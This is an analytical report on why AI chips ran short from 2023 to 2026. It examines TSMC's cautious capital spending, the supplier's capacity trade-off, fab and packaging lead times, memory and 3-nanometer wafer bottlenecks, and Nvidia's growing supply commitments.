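*TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 article in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, puts much of the blame on TSMC. The company raised its capital spending sharply in 2021 because of the pandemic chip shortage and its hopes for 5G. It then cut spending in 2023 and again in 2024, the two years after ChatGPT's release. Fabs take years to build, so the article attributes the shortage of early 2026 to those cuts and calls TSMC a "brake" on AI. TSMC avoided the risk of empty factories, but the hyperscalers lost revenue they could have earned with more chips.

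Companies elsewhere in the supply chain had money too. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results*, the company spent $8.04 billion buying back its own shares in the year to April 2023, more than the $7.27 billion it had promised suppliers for inventory, future supply and capacity. TSMC itself ended 2025 with $98 billion in cash and securities.

The missing capacity was also cheap compared with what buyers were spending. TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2025. It had set aside 10 to 20 percent of that year's capital spending, or $4 billion to $8 billion, for packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet had spent $246 billion in 2024, and 2 or 3 percent of that would have paid for the whole expansion a year or two earlier.

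### TSMC's spending and its customers' spending

TSMC spent much more cautiously than the companies that use its chips. The table's figures for TSMC's spending in 2024 and 2025 come from TSMC, and the share for 2022 comes from The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. The other figures are rounded from the companies' accounts.

| Year | TSMC's capital spending | Share of TSMC's sales | Capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet |
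|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $36 billion | about half | about $150 billion |
| 2023 | about $30 billion | about 44% | about $150 billion |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | 33% | $246 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | 33% | about $410 billion |

Between 2022 and 2025, the four hyperscalers' spending rose 2.7-fold, while TSMC's rose by about an eighth. But almost all of the hyperscalers' increase came after 2023. Their total spending was flat in the first year of the shortage, partly because Amazon was spending less on warehouses, and TSMC's chairman noted that spending on AI processors was displacing spending on ordinary servers. A supplier who looked at these totals in 2023 would not have seen a boom. Stratechery's argument is therefore stronger for 2024, when TSMC's spending fell slightly again while its customers' spending rose by more than 60 percent.

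Other suppliers were cautious too. The Economist compared the five largest hyperscalers (the four above plus Oracle) with about 50 makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment. The hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to rise from $234 billion in 2024 to $677 billion in 2026, or by 190 percent. The suppliers' was rising from $153 billion to $223 billion, or by 45 percent. (The $234 billion for five companies is less than the $246 billion for four in the table, so the two counts must define capital spending differently.)

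TSMC has since increased its capital spending. In July 2026, it raised that year's capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, about twice what it had spent in 2024 (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). In October, it raised its forecast for sales growth to 44 percent but left the budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). The budget is therefore 34 to 36 percent of expected sales. The often-quoted fall in capital spending from half of sales to a third was complete by 2024, and spending has roughly kept pace with revenue since.

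Capital spending as a share of sales is a poor measure of how much capacity TSMC adds. Sales also rise when prices do, and an analyst on the January 2026 call estimated that the average price of a TSMC wafer had risen about 20 percent in each of the previous two years. Each dollar of spending also buys less capacity. TSMC says that a production line for its newest chips, the 2-nanometer generation, costs substantially more than a 3-nanometer line of the same size.

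Total spending also doesn't show what TSMC bought. In 2024 the total fell slightly, but CoWoS capacity grew 2.6-fold. TSMC was cutting back on expensive wafer fabs, which it had too many of, while adding comparatively cheap packaging lines. The heavy spending of 2021 and 2022 had paid for leading-edge wafer capacity, some of which stood idle in 2023. So the industry did commit a great deal of money early, but much of it went to a part of the process that turned out not to be scarce. More money in 2022 would have helped H100 buyers only if TSMC had also guessed that packaging would run short.

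### How much capacity should a supplier build?

A supplier that expects demand to grow can still have good reason to build less than its customers want. Operations researchers study this choice as the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller should keep adding papers until

chance that supply covers demand = L ÷ (L + C)

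Here L is the profit lost on each missing unit and C is the cost of each unit left over. If F is the chance that supply already covers demand, one more unit earns L with probability 1 − F and loses C with probability F. Adding units stops raising expected profit when (1 − F) × L equals F × C, and solving for F gives the formula.

In an invented example, demand for next year's accelerators could be anywhere from 100,000 to 300,000, with every number equally likely. The factory capacity to make one accelerator a year costs $400 a year, whether or not anyone uses it. A foundry (a contract chipmaker such as TSMC) charges $1,100 for its work on each accelerator and spends $100 on materials. It earns $600 on each accelerator it makes and loses $400 on each one it could have made but nobody ordered. After paying the foundry and buying the memory, the chip designer keeps $19,000 from each one it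 sells.

| | Foundry decides and pays for idle capacity | Designer decides and pays for idle capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Profit lost per missing accelerator | $600 | $19,000 |
| Cost per idle unit of capacity | $400 | $400 |
| Best chance of covering demand | 60% | 98% |
| Capacity | 220,000 | 296,000 |

The foundry builds about a quarter less than the designer would, although both have the same forecast and neither is making a mistake. If demand is 300,000, customers will go without 80,000 accelerators and complain that the foundry was too timid. If demand is 150,000, the foundry will have 70,000 units of idle capacity, and its customers will have lost nothing.

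The designer can fix this by taking on the risk. If it promised to pay the foundry $400 for every idle unit above 220,000, up to 296,000, about 60,000 of those extra units would stand idle in an average year, costing the designer $24 million. It would also sell about 16,000 more accelerators and, because its margins are so high, earn about $300 million on them.

An idle unit of capacity can cost a real foundry more than $400. An unneeded factory can stand idle for years, and Stratechery points out that nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital costs, which don't shrink when orders do. Spare capacity also weakens the foundry's bargaining position on every chip it sells. If these effects raise the cost of an idle unit to $800, the foundry's best choice of capacity falls to 186,000 units, which is below the average forecast of 200,000 and has a 43 percent chance of covering demand.

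The risk also differs by component. CoWoS lines have few customers outside AI, so the formula predicts the most caution in packaging, where the 2023 shortage appeared. It doesn't explain why TSMC then expanded packaging so much faster than wafer production. Packaging lines cost far less and take less time to build, so building too many would have done TSMC less harm.

A higher price would encourage the foundry to build more. In the example, if it charged another $600, it would earn $1,200 on each accelerator and choose a capacity of 250,000. But TSMC has avoided sudden price increases. In July 2026 Wei said that customers couldn't survive if TSMC raised its prices four- or fivefold, and that he didn't want to squeeze them out of the market. TSMC's gross margin has still risen, from 56.1 percent in 2024 to 59.9 percent in 2025 and 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Its capital budget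 rose too, as the formula predicts, although better forecasts of demand would have had the same effect.

### Who would carry the risk?

If guarantees are as much of a bargain for a chip designer as this example suggests, the supply-limited reading needs an explanation for why Nvidia didn't pay for far more capacity in 2022 or early 2023.

Nvidia paid for some supply in advance. At the end of April 2023, it had $3.40 billion in prepaid supply agreements, in addition to the $7.27 billion it had promised suppliers. The promised amount was about three times the cost of everything Nvidia had sold in the previous quarter. That would have given suppliers confidence for less than a year, while a new fab takes two or three years to build and needs customers for many years afterward. Nvidia was also putting less money into prepayments than it had a year earlier, which is understandable because it had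 just been stuck with too many chips in 2022. It increased its commitments later, and by 2026 they were many times larger.

In *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia describes the whole supply chain as a contest over this risk, in which each company wants to profit from AI while someone else bears the loss if demand disappoints. He expected TSMC to build less capacity than peak demand would require, because it has the strongest bargaining position and Nvidia has no alternative supplier. He also expected it to build less 2-nanometer capacity than AI chip designers asked for.

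In other parts of the supply chain, the big technology companies did take on the risk. The developers who build data centers for them start construction only after signing a lease of 15 or 20 years, long enough to earn back the investment. Makers of generators and cooling systems found the size of the orders hard to believe and feared excess capacity, so cloud companies promised to buy several years of output. These suppliers expanded once customers had promised to pay, which supports the view that money was the limit.

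TSMC says it collects forecasts from its customers and from the cloud companies that buy from them, then makes its own. Wei doesn't simply add up the forecasts he hears. "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth," he told analysts in July 2026. For example, two chip designers might each sincerely expect to win 60 percent of the same market, and a foundry that built for both would have a sixth of its capacity idle. TSMC was also checking the progress of customers' data centers, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure that chips would not end up in storage.

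Wei had warned in January that it would be "a big disaster" for TSMC if it spent its $52 billion to $56 billion carelessly (Nenni, 2026, *TSMC 2025 Fourth Quarter Earnings Conference*). He had checked the cloud companies' finances and found the companies "very rich," richer than TSMC. This suggests that a lack of money was less of a problem than who would lose it if the forecasts were wrong.

Investors add to the pressure. After TSMC raised its budget in July, S&P Global (2026) found that analysts had lowered their forecasts of its free cash flow, the cash left after investment. Morningstar thought TSMC had raised the budget because hyperscalers had raised theirs for 2027. If so, TSMC builds after its customers announce their spending, and the chips from its new fabs arrive two or three years later.

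### Altman's $7 trillion

In early 2024, Sam Altman reportedly sought $7 trillion for chips and other AI infrastructure, about 235 times TSMC's capital spending that year. Epoch AI notes that investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief, and cites the episode as evidence that nobody will pay for a thousandfold increase in computing in one step.

Altman's $7 trillion plan isn't good evidence that chipmakers turned away available money, because he was still trying to raise it and depended on investors who did not believe in the plan. The money would not have ended the shortage quickly either. Based on Epoch AI's lead times, a new leading-edge fab funded in early 2024 would have started delivering chips in 2028 or 2029.

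The reaction does show how different the two sides' expectations were. Altman later urged TSMC to "just build more capacity," according to The Economist, but without a guarantee, TSMC would have borne most of the loss if it had built too much. Stratechery argues that such appeals can't work and that only competition will make TSMC take more risk. If Intel or Samsung were a real alternative, TSMC would have to worry about losing customers as well as about idle fabs.

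Events in 2026 partly fit that prediction. In March Elon Musk announced the Terafab, a chip factory meant eventually to make more processing power each year than the whole industry does now, though The Economist did not expect it to produce anything before 2028. By October TSMC was discussing whether it could use and run the Terafab's capacity. It had also decided to add another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, and Wei said TSMC did not want to leave any business to others, according to *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the call (张, 2026). TSMC used to stop adding capacity for a generation of chips once it had reached the planned level. Competition may have changed that practice, but demand was also rising quickly, and Wei had said in July that a customer can't switch foundries the way a shopper switches brands of milk.

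### What money cannot hurry

Even a supplier with a full guarantee needs time to build. The table gives all of Epoch AI's 2025 estimates of lead times. The sums are an AI developer's investment in computing, and the second column lists the slowest requirement for an investment of that size.

| Investment in computing | Main constraint | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
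| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading an existing fab | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

Lead time grows by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, a range of four tenfold steps, so Epoch AI estimates roughly one extra year per step. Later in the same essay, it calls four months per step plausible "instead of 8 months," so its estimates range from four months to a year. Lead time also doesn't grow evenly with each step, since upgrading a fab takes no longer than building a very large data center.

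Some builders are much faster, as xAI was with Colossus, and a government that treated AI as an emergency could shorten other projects. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money. But Epoch AI did not count the time needed to train workers, and a lab that pays for a new fab's worth of chips may have to share the output with TSMC's other customers.

Epoch AI forecast a slowdown based on both investors' uncertainty and longer lead times. Because investors are unsure of the returns, they prefer to increase spending about tenfold, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide on the next increase. Longer lead times lengthen each round. On the trend of the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the accumulating delays to postpone that to about 2035. A bold enough investor could skip the waiting between rounds,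 but construction would still take years.

The longest delays in building chip capacity come from four things: tools, buildings, yields and people.

Most of the advanced equipment for a fab upgrade comes from the Dutch company ASML, and Epoch AI puts the delivery time at 12 to 18 months. In July 2026, TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it plans with toolmakers well in advance. By September, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* was reporting tool shortages, and in October TSMC acknowledged that supply was tight. ASML had announced in July that it would expand its output of the most advanced printing machines for 2028. Like foundries, toolmakers have to pay for capacity before they know whether orders will last, so a tool shortage is partly the result of their earlier caution.

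Wei says a new fab takes two to three years to build. US fabs took about two and a half years to construct between 2010 and 2020. Federal environmental reviews averaged four and a half years, though Epoch AI expects them to matter less now. Production also starts well after the building is finished. TSMC had completed construction of its second Arizona fab by January 2026 but doesn't expect volume production there until the third quarter of 2027. It is rushing to install machines in that fab, but this has brought production forward only slightly.

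Yield improves with practice. Engineers run wafers through the fab, look for defects, adjust the process and try again. An advanced wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in the fab, so a team that waited for every full result would get about three tries a year. Teams overlap their experiments to go faster, but a bigger budget doesn't make a wafer finish sooner. TSMC says that development, construction and the increase to full production now take five to seven years for a new generation.

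The supply of trained workers may be the hardest limit to measure. In January 2026 an analyst asked TSMC about reports that it was struggling to train enough engineers in Taiwan and the United States, and Wei's answer covered only construction times and productivity. Negele and colleagues estimate that a shortage of skilled workers makes it unlikely that chip production alone could provide more than 10³⁶ FLOP in total by 2034. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, each capable of around 10¹⁵ operations a second. If that stock grew 2.5-fold a year and every chip ran constantly at full speed, the total by the end of 2034 would be about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which is hundreds of times less than 10³⁶. A lack of staff could easily delay a particular fab, but on this estimate present growth could still continue for years.

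Existing factories can sometimes produce more. TSMC has been converting 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips, shifting work between generations, and getting more wafers out of the same machines. These measures are quick, but they add little capacity compared with what AI companies want. TSMC told investors in October 2026 that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. At 7 percent a year, capacity takes about ten years to double.

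### If someone had paid in January 2023

Suppose that in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, a hyperscaler had foreseen how much computing AI would need and had offered to pay for any capacity suppliers would build. The lead times suggest when that money would have produced more chips.

| What the hyperscaler pays for | When the industry's output rises |
|---|---|
| H100s from existing production lines | It doesn't; another buyer goes without |
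| More CoWoS packaging lines | From late 2023, but mostly in 2024 |
| A new memory plant | Late 2024 at the earliest |
| New machines in an existing fab | Around early 2025 |
| A new leading-edge fab | 2025–2026 by Wei's estimate, 2027–2028 by Epoch AI's |

No offer made after ChatGPT's release could have prevented the 2023 shortage, because somebody would have had to pay for more packaging and memory capacity in 2021 or 2022, before there was a product to justify it. For about the first year and a half, factory capacity limited the supply of chips, and a buyer willing to spend more or take more risk could only have got them ahead of other buyers.

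The objection is stronger for 2024 and 2025. The hyperscaler's money could have brought forward much of the packaging expansion, at a small cost compared with what buyers were spending on chips. The hyperscaler would also have had to pay for more memory. TSMC was already expanding packaging quickly, so nobody can say how many more chips a guarantee would have produced. But some of the shortage in those years resulted from caution in 2023 by chip designers, cloud companies and TSMC.

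Over three years or more, chip supply depends mostly on spending decisions, because companies can order more tools, train more engineers and build more fabs if they start early enough. Wafer capacity in 2026 depended heavily on what TSMC chose to build in 2023 and 2024. AI companies were already spending as fast as suppliers could deliver and couldn't get more chips at the going price, so their budgets were not what limited supply. The reluctance to invest came mostly from suppliers, and buyers could have reduced it by accepting more of the risk.

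Because new fabs take years to produce chips, a sudden jump in computing is unlikely even if money is the limit in the long run. A developer that raised $300 billion in December 2026 and spent it on new leading-edge fabs would wait until about 2031 for the chips, unless it could outbid other buyers for chips from existing fabs.

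## 2026: the shortage returns in memory and leading-edge wafers

By the end of 2025, TSMC had almost five times as much CoWoS capacity as two years earlier, and the world's supply of HBM had nearly doubled in a year. The new capacity ended the shortage for small customers for a time. In October 2025, an H100 on a one-year contract rented for about $1.70 an hour, a little over half the 2023 price. But the shortage returned in 2026, which suggests that the 2023 shortage was more than a temporary mismatch between a surprise product and the factories of the day.

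The price of a one-year H100 contract then rose 38 percent in five months, according to SemiAnalysis, passing $2 an hour in late January 2026 and reaching $2.35 in March. That was still below the 2023 price, but Nvidia had by then been selling the H100's faster successor, Blackwell, in volume for more than a year. Most people in the market had expected Blackwell to push H100 rents down further. If rents had fallen at the rate implied by Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent more computing per dollar each year, an H100 that rented for $3 an hour in the autumn of 2023 would have cost about $1.10 in March 2026, less than half the actual price.

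Customers had trouble finding chips at any price. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some owners renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had charged two or three years earlier. Some tenants divided up their clusters and sublet them. Start-ups had done the same in 2024, but to recover money from chips they no longer wanted.

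SemiAnalysis sells this data and arranges some of the rentals itself, so it gains when people believe chips are scarce. Its stories deserve more caution than its prices, which it collects in a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers and checks against completed deals.

By January, memory had become so expensive that server makers raised the prices of AI servers, and by more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud companies were short of money at the new prices and delayed or abandoned clusters that no longer looked profitable. This contributed to the shortage by keeping chips that others would have used off the rental market.

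### Why agents need so much hardware

SemiAnalysis attributes the surge in demand to image and video generators, popular open models and, above all, agents, which are AI systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks. The most visible agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later. Chiam and colleagues say the company added $6 billion of that in February alone and would have added more with more computing power.

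An agent uses far more hardware than a chatbot for each word it writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out why, using Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion weights, as its example. The model first processes everything in the request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For every token the chips have to read all the weights from HBM, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for each earlier token in the conversation. For a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that serves B users at the same time, the reading takes

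time per token = (500 GB + B × cache per user) ÷ 576 TB per second

The 500 gigabytes are the weights. All the users share the work of reading them, so each user's share is small when many are served at once. But each user also has a separate cache, which grows with the length of the request. It takes up about 0.28 gigabytes with 8,000 tokens of input and about 4.2 gigabytes with 128,000, which an agent can easily reach when it works through a large program. It takes about 1,800 users with short requests, but only about 120 agents, to add as much reading as the weights require.

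Long requests also need more arithmetic before the first word of the answer appears. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs on real hardware, then used it to estimate the output of all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These 3.4 million Blackwell chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing. They could generate 20 billion tokens a second when answering requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million when answering requests of 128,000. A move from chatbots to agents can therefore cause a shortage even if the number of users stays the same.

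Epoch AI estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, based partly on how much employees at Apple and Meta use AI, extrapolated to all software engineers who use it daily. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to serve it 3.4-fold, so the ratio of demand to capacity almost triples each year. The table shows how long demand would take to catch up with capacity if both estimates describe the end of 2025.

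| Length of request | Capacity, tokens per second | Time to catch up, high estimate of demand | Time to catch up, low estimate of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 1.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 5 months | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | Already exceeded | 10 months |

The answers range from "already" to 2030, so the calculation can't be used to date the shortage. It also leaves out 60 percent of the world's AI computing, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how large the models in use are. The tenfold growth figure is uncertain too, because it comes from token counts at Google and across the industry that mix short requests that need little computing with long ones. The rise in rents is better evidence that demand had caught up by early 2026. Epoch AI gives a reason why demand could catch up so quickly and why memory would come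 under strain.

### Google, Amazon and Nvidia move to the same factories

TSMC had spare wafers in 2023, and even in 2025 AI chips took only about 12 percent of advanced logic. Most of Nvidia's chips were made on older lines than the newest phone processors. The H100 and Blackwell use versions of TSMC's 4-nanometer process. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines had made phone and personal computer chips since 2023, mainly for Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel.

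In 2026 the AI companies moved together to the 3-nanometer process. Google had started in 2025 with the seventh version of its TPU, and demand from Anthropic and others greatly increased Google's orders. Amazon's Trainium3 and Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, followed in 2026, and AMD was already using the process. Chiam and colleagues note that Nvidia also needed 3-nanometer wafers for the Vera processors and network switches that go into the same racks.

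A designer who wants more computing on a chip needs a process that packs transistors more tightly, because the die is already about as large as the printing machines allow. Engineers design each chip for one process, and moving it to another takes a long redesign. A company whose next product is a 3-nanometer chip therefore can't use idle capacity on an older line.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI products would take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. These are forecasts from the firm's own model, and they can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's 12 percent for 2025, which covers several generations of advanced logic rather than one. But they show how wafers could run short while AI still used a modest part of the world's advanced chipmaking.

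TSMC had little room to increase production. Chiam and colleagues expected its 3-nanometer lines to run above 100 percent of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, with some manufacturing steps moved to other fabs to produce more wafers. TSMC could not install more machines because its cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, were full, and new ones take years to build. Chiam and colleagues thought TSMC would be unable to meet demand in full for the next two years. A major reason was its cautious spending in 2023 and 2024.

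The quickest source of extra wafers was the phone industry. Phone makers planned to use 437,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues estimate that if TSMC gave a quarter of those to AI companies, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUs. The Rubin figure is only about six chips per wafer. A wafer normally yields thirty to fifty good dies of the largest size, enough for at least fifteen chips with two such dies each, so the estimate may include the other silicon that a Rubin rack needs.

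Packaging, the bottleneck of 2023, had become easier to get. Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS in March as "tight but easing," and TSMC was planning its packaging lines around the supply of 3-nanometer wafers. Customers also had alternatives to TSMC. Amkor packaged some of the H200s that Nvidia made for China, and Google and Amazon were starting to use EMIB, a rival process from Intel. Expanding packaging had raised output, but under the minimum rule it did so only until wafers and memory became the limit.

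### Ordinary memory becomes more profitable than HBM

Memory prices rose even faster than rents. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for DDR5, the standard memory in servers and personal computers, were on track to be about five times as high in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Prices for the low-power memory used in phones and some AI servers were on track to be about four times as high.

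HBM was one cause, because memory makers had been converting their lines to it. Chiam and colleagues expected HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026, to need almost four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, up from about three times. Their estimates imply that HBM made up about 9 percent of the DRAM bits that customers wanted that year but, at three to four times the area per bit, needed between 22 and 28 percent of the wafers.

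AI servers were using more ordinary memory too. Each Vera processor in a Rubin rack has 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor. Cloud companies were also replacing many of their aging servers. A Rubin chip has 50% more HBM than the first Blackwell chips, and Nvidia wants that memory to run at speeds that suppliers struggle to reach consistently, so some of what they make doesn't meet its requirements.

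The price of DDR5 then began to discourage memory makers from making more HBM. They had converted wafers to HBM because it earned them more. But they sell HBM at prices agreed well in advance, and by March their margins on ordinary DRAM had matched or passed those on HBM. Moving another wafer to HBM might therefore reduce their profits. Chiam and colleagues concluded that AI chip designers would have to pay more for HBM in their 2027 contracts. If the higher prices drew more wafers to HBM, ordinary memory would become scarcer still.

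Makers of consumer electronics bore much of the cost. Higher memory prices make phones more expensive to build, and buyers delay replacing their old ones. Early in 2026 phone companies were still placing orders in the expectation of slight sales growth, but Chiam and colleagues already saw signs of a fall of more than 10 percent. They expected a decline of 10 to 15 percent across consumer devices. Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise also competed for memory and made business customers wait longer for AI servers, Manufacturing Dive reported in the summer.

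Weaker sales of phones and computers free some memory for AI. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25 percent cut in consumer shipments would release nearly 28 billion gigabits of DRAM, equal to almost 80 percent of the year's demand for HBM. But the wafers used to make that DRAM would yield only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM, so HBM supply would grow by 20 to 27 percent. A 10 percent cut, closer to what they expected, would add 8 to 11 percent.

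Even so, this was a reserve that H100 buyers lacked in 2023, because phone makers were not using CoWoS lines and so could not be outbid for them. The 700,000 extra Rubins would need about 1.6 billion gigabits of HBM. If each gigabit of HBM takes as much wafer capacity as four gigabits of ordinary DRAM, that would use the wafers for 6.5 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM. A 10 percent fall in consumer shipments would release about 11 billion. On paper, then, AI companies could have taken both the logic and the memory from phones if they had paid enough.

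In 2026 the market still met the definition of supply-limited, because suppliers had nothing more to sell at the going price. A higher price could have brought more AI chips, but only after about half a year and by reducing the supply of other electronics. The gain would also have been modest, since 700,000 more chips is roughly an eighth of the 6 million or so Blackwell-sized chips that Nvidia's packaging supply allowed in 2025.

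### Nvidia promises its suppliers $390 billion

Nvidia responded by taking on the risk that its suppliers had been reluctant to bear. The table compares its supply commitments with its cost of goods sold in the same quarter. The figure for October 2025 comes from Boardroom Alpha's copy of Nvidia's accounts, and those for April and July 2026 come from Manufacturing Dive.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Cost of goods sold in the quarter | Quarters of cost that the commitments cover |
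|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $7.3 billion | $2.5 billion | 3 |
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $15.2 billion | 3 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | n/a | n/a |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 12 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29.2 billion | 13 |

Nvidia's revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2027 was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of a filing that Nvidia made on November 17. Shilov (2026) gives the same revenue figure in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The fuller quarterly report, which might show what the money is for, is late because Nvidia is investigating problems with its internal controls, according to CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"*.

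By October 2026, Nvidia's commitments covered more than three years of costs at the current rate. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that some of the agreements run to the end of the decade. That is long enough for a supplier to build a plant and use it. The increase in commitments overstates how many more parts Nvidia will receive, because memory costs several times what it did in 2025.

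On August 26 Huang, then still chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had secured enough supply for revenue to grow by 70 percent in fiscal 2028, which starts on February 1, 2027, but that demand was higher. He said "we just need a lot more" supply, according to Manufacturing Dive. Colette Kress, the finance chief, expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that fiscal year, in early 2028. She said memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further.

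Huang had strong incentives to say this. The 70 percent forecast was Nvidia's first for a year ahead, and *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) describes it as an answer to critics who thought AI was a bubble. The forecast implied $100 billion more revenue than analysts had expected, and the shares rose more than 4 percent that evening. Talk of scarcity also encourages customers to order early and suppliers to build.

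By November Nvidia had raised the forecast to about 75 percent. Huang had resigned, and Kress was interim chief executive. The shares had lost more than 36 percent in a month (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). Nvidia's managers therefore had even more reason to sound confident than in August.

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers are better evidence of strong demand than the forecasts, since Nvidia will lose a great deal of money if the demand isn't there. Between July and October it promised suppliers another $111 billion and then raised its forecast. It was also arranging for Amkor, Siliconware and several chip substrate makers to expand, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*.

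Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, up 110 percent from a year before. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, compared with $11 billion for Blackwell in its first. Kerravala writes that the largest cloud companies put Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell took.

Nvidia's margins rose sharply with the shortage in 2023. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent in the October 2026 quarter, but the company expected it to fall to 71 to 72 percent in the next. At the middle of that range, Nvidia's costs would rise by 27 percent in a quarter while its revenue rose by 12 percent. Meanwhile, TSMC's margin had kept climbing, and memory makers were charging several times their old prices. Nvidia's suppliers now had the scarcest products and were collecting more of the profit. Shilov reports that Nvidia was revising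 its pricing for fiscal 2028 because of rising costs.

In early December 2026 there was little sign that the shortage was easing, except in packaging. TSMC had told investors in October that it saw no slowdown in demand. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January, which has an extra week. Revenue per week would therefore rise by only about 4 percent, after growth of 20 percent in the previous quarter. Either the forecast was cautious, which would fit with Nvidia having just beaten analysts' expectations by almost $7 billion, or the company could not get many more parts before January.

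### Can the buyers keep paying?

The largest buyers were still raising their budgets in 2026. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together they planned to spend up to $740 billion, 80 percent more than in 2025. Chiam and colleagues argued in March that these companies would have spent more if they could have bought more chips.

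The building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow by October, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), so they had to borrow or use up savings. Both are very profitable and can do that for some time, but further increases in spending depend on lenders and shareholders as well as on managers' ambitions, which was not true in 2023.

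AI developers are in a weaker position. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI disputes this and says it is growing rapidly. Two months is a short time, and revenue may have been flat because OpenAI lacked the chips to serve new customers. Weaker demand would matter a great deal, though, because OpenAI has promised to pay for much of the computing capacity that others are building.

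A larger share of Nvidia's sales now goes to customers of this kind. According to secwatch.observer's summary, its revenue in the October quarter was $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. The second figure was almost three times as much as a year before. The growth rates imply that hyperscalers' share of data center revenue fell from about 69 percent to 56 percent over that year. Many of the smaller clouds buy chips with borrowed money and repay it from long contracts with AI laboratories.

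Nvidia has been helping to finance them. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* lists $29 billion in agreements to rent computing from cloud companies, along with credit support for AI data centers, including up to $105 billion for an OpenAI campus in Ohio. Credit support means Nvidia may have to pay if the customer can't. By October, its commitments to suppliers and customers totaled $540 billion, according to Shilov.

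A seller with more orders than it can fill shouldn't need to lend its customers money, so these deals are the clearest sign that budgets had begun to matter. They may have other purposes, such as reserving electricity and buildings for Nvidia's chips or keeping customers away from Google's TPUs. If Nvidia had withdrawn its support, other buyers might have taken the chips, as they did when Chinese orders disappeared in 2023. But without that support, some of the demand Nvidia calls unmet would probably not exist at current prices.

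Fiscal 2028 will be the harder test, because Nvidia's revenue can grow by 75 percent that year only if its customers spend 75 percent more on its products. If the four largest technology companies raised their capital spending that much again, it would reach about $1.3 trillion. Suppliers are building for that demand because Nvidia has promised to buy their parts, and if its customers can't pay, Nvidia will be left with those parts.
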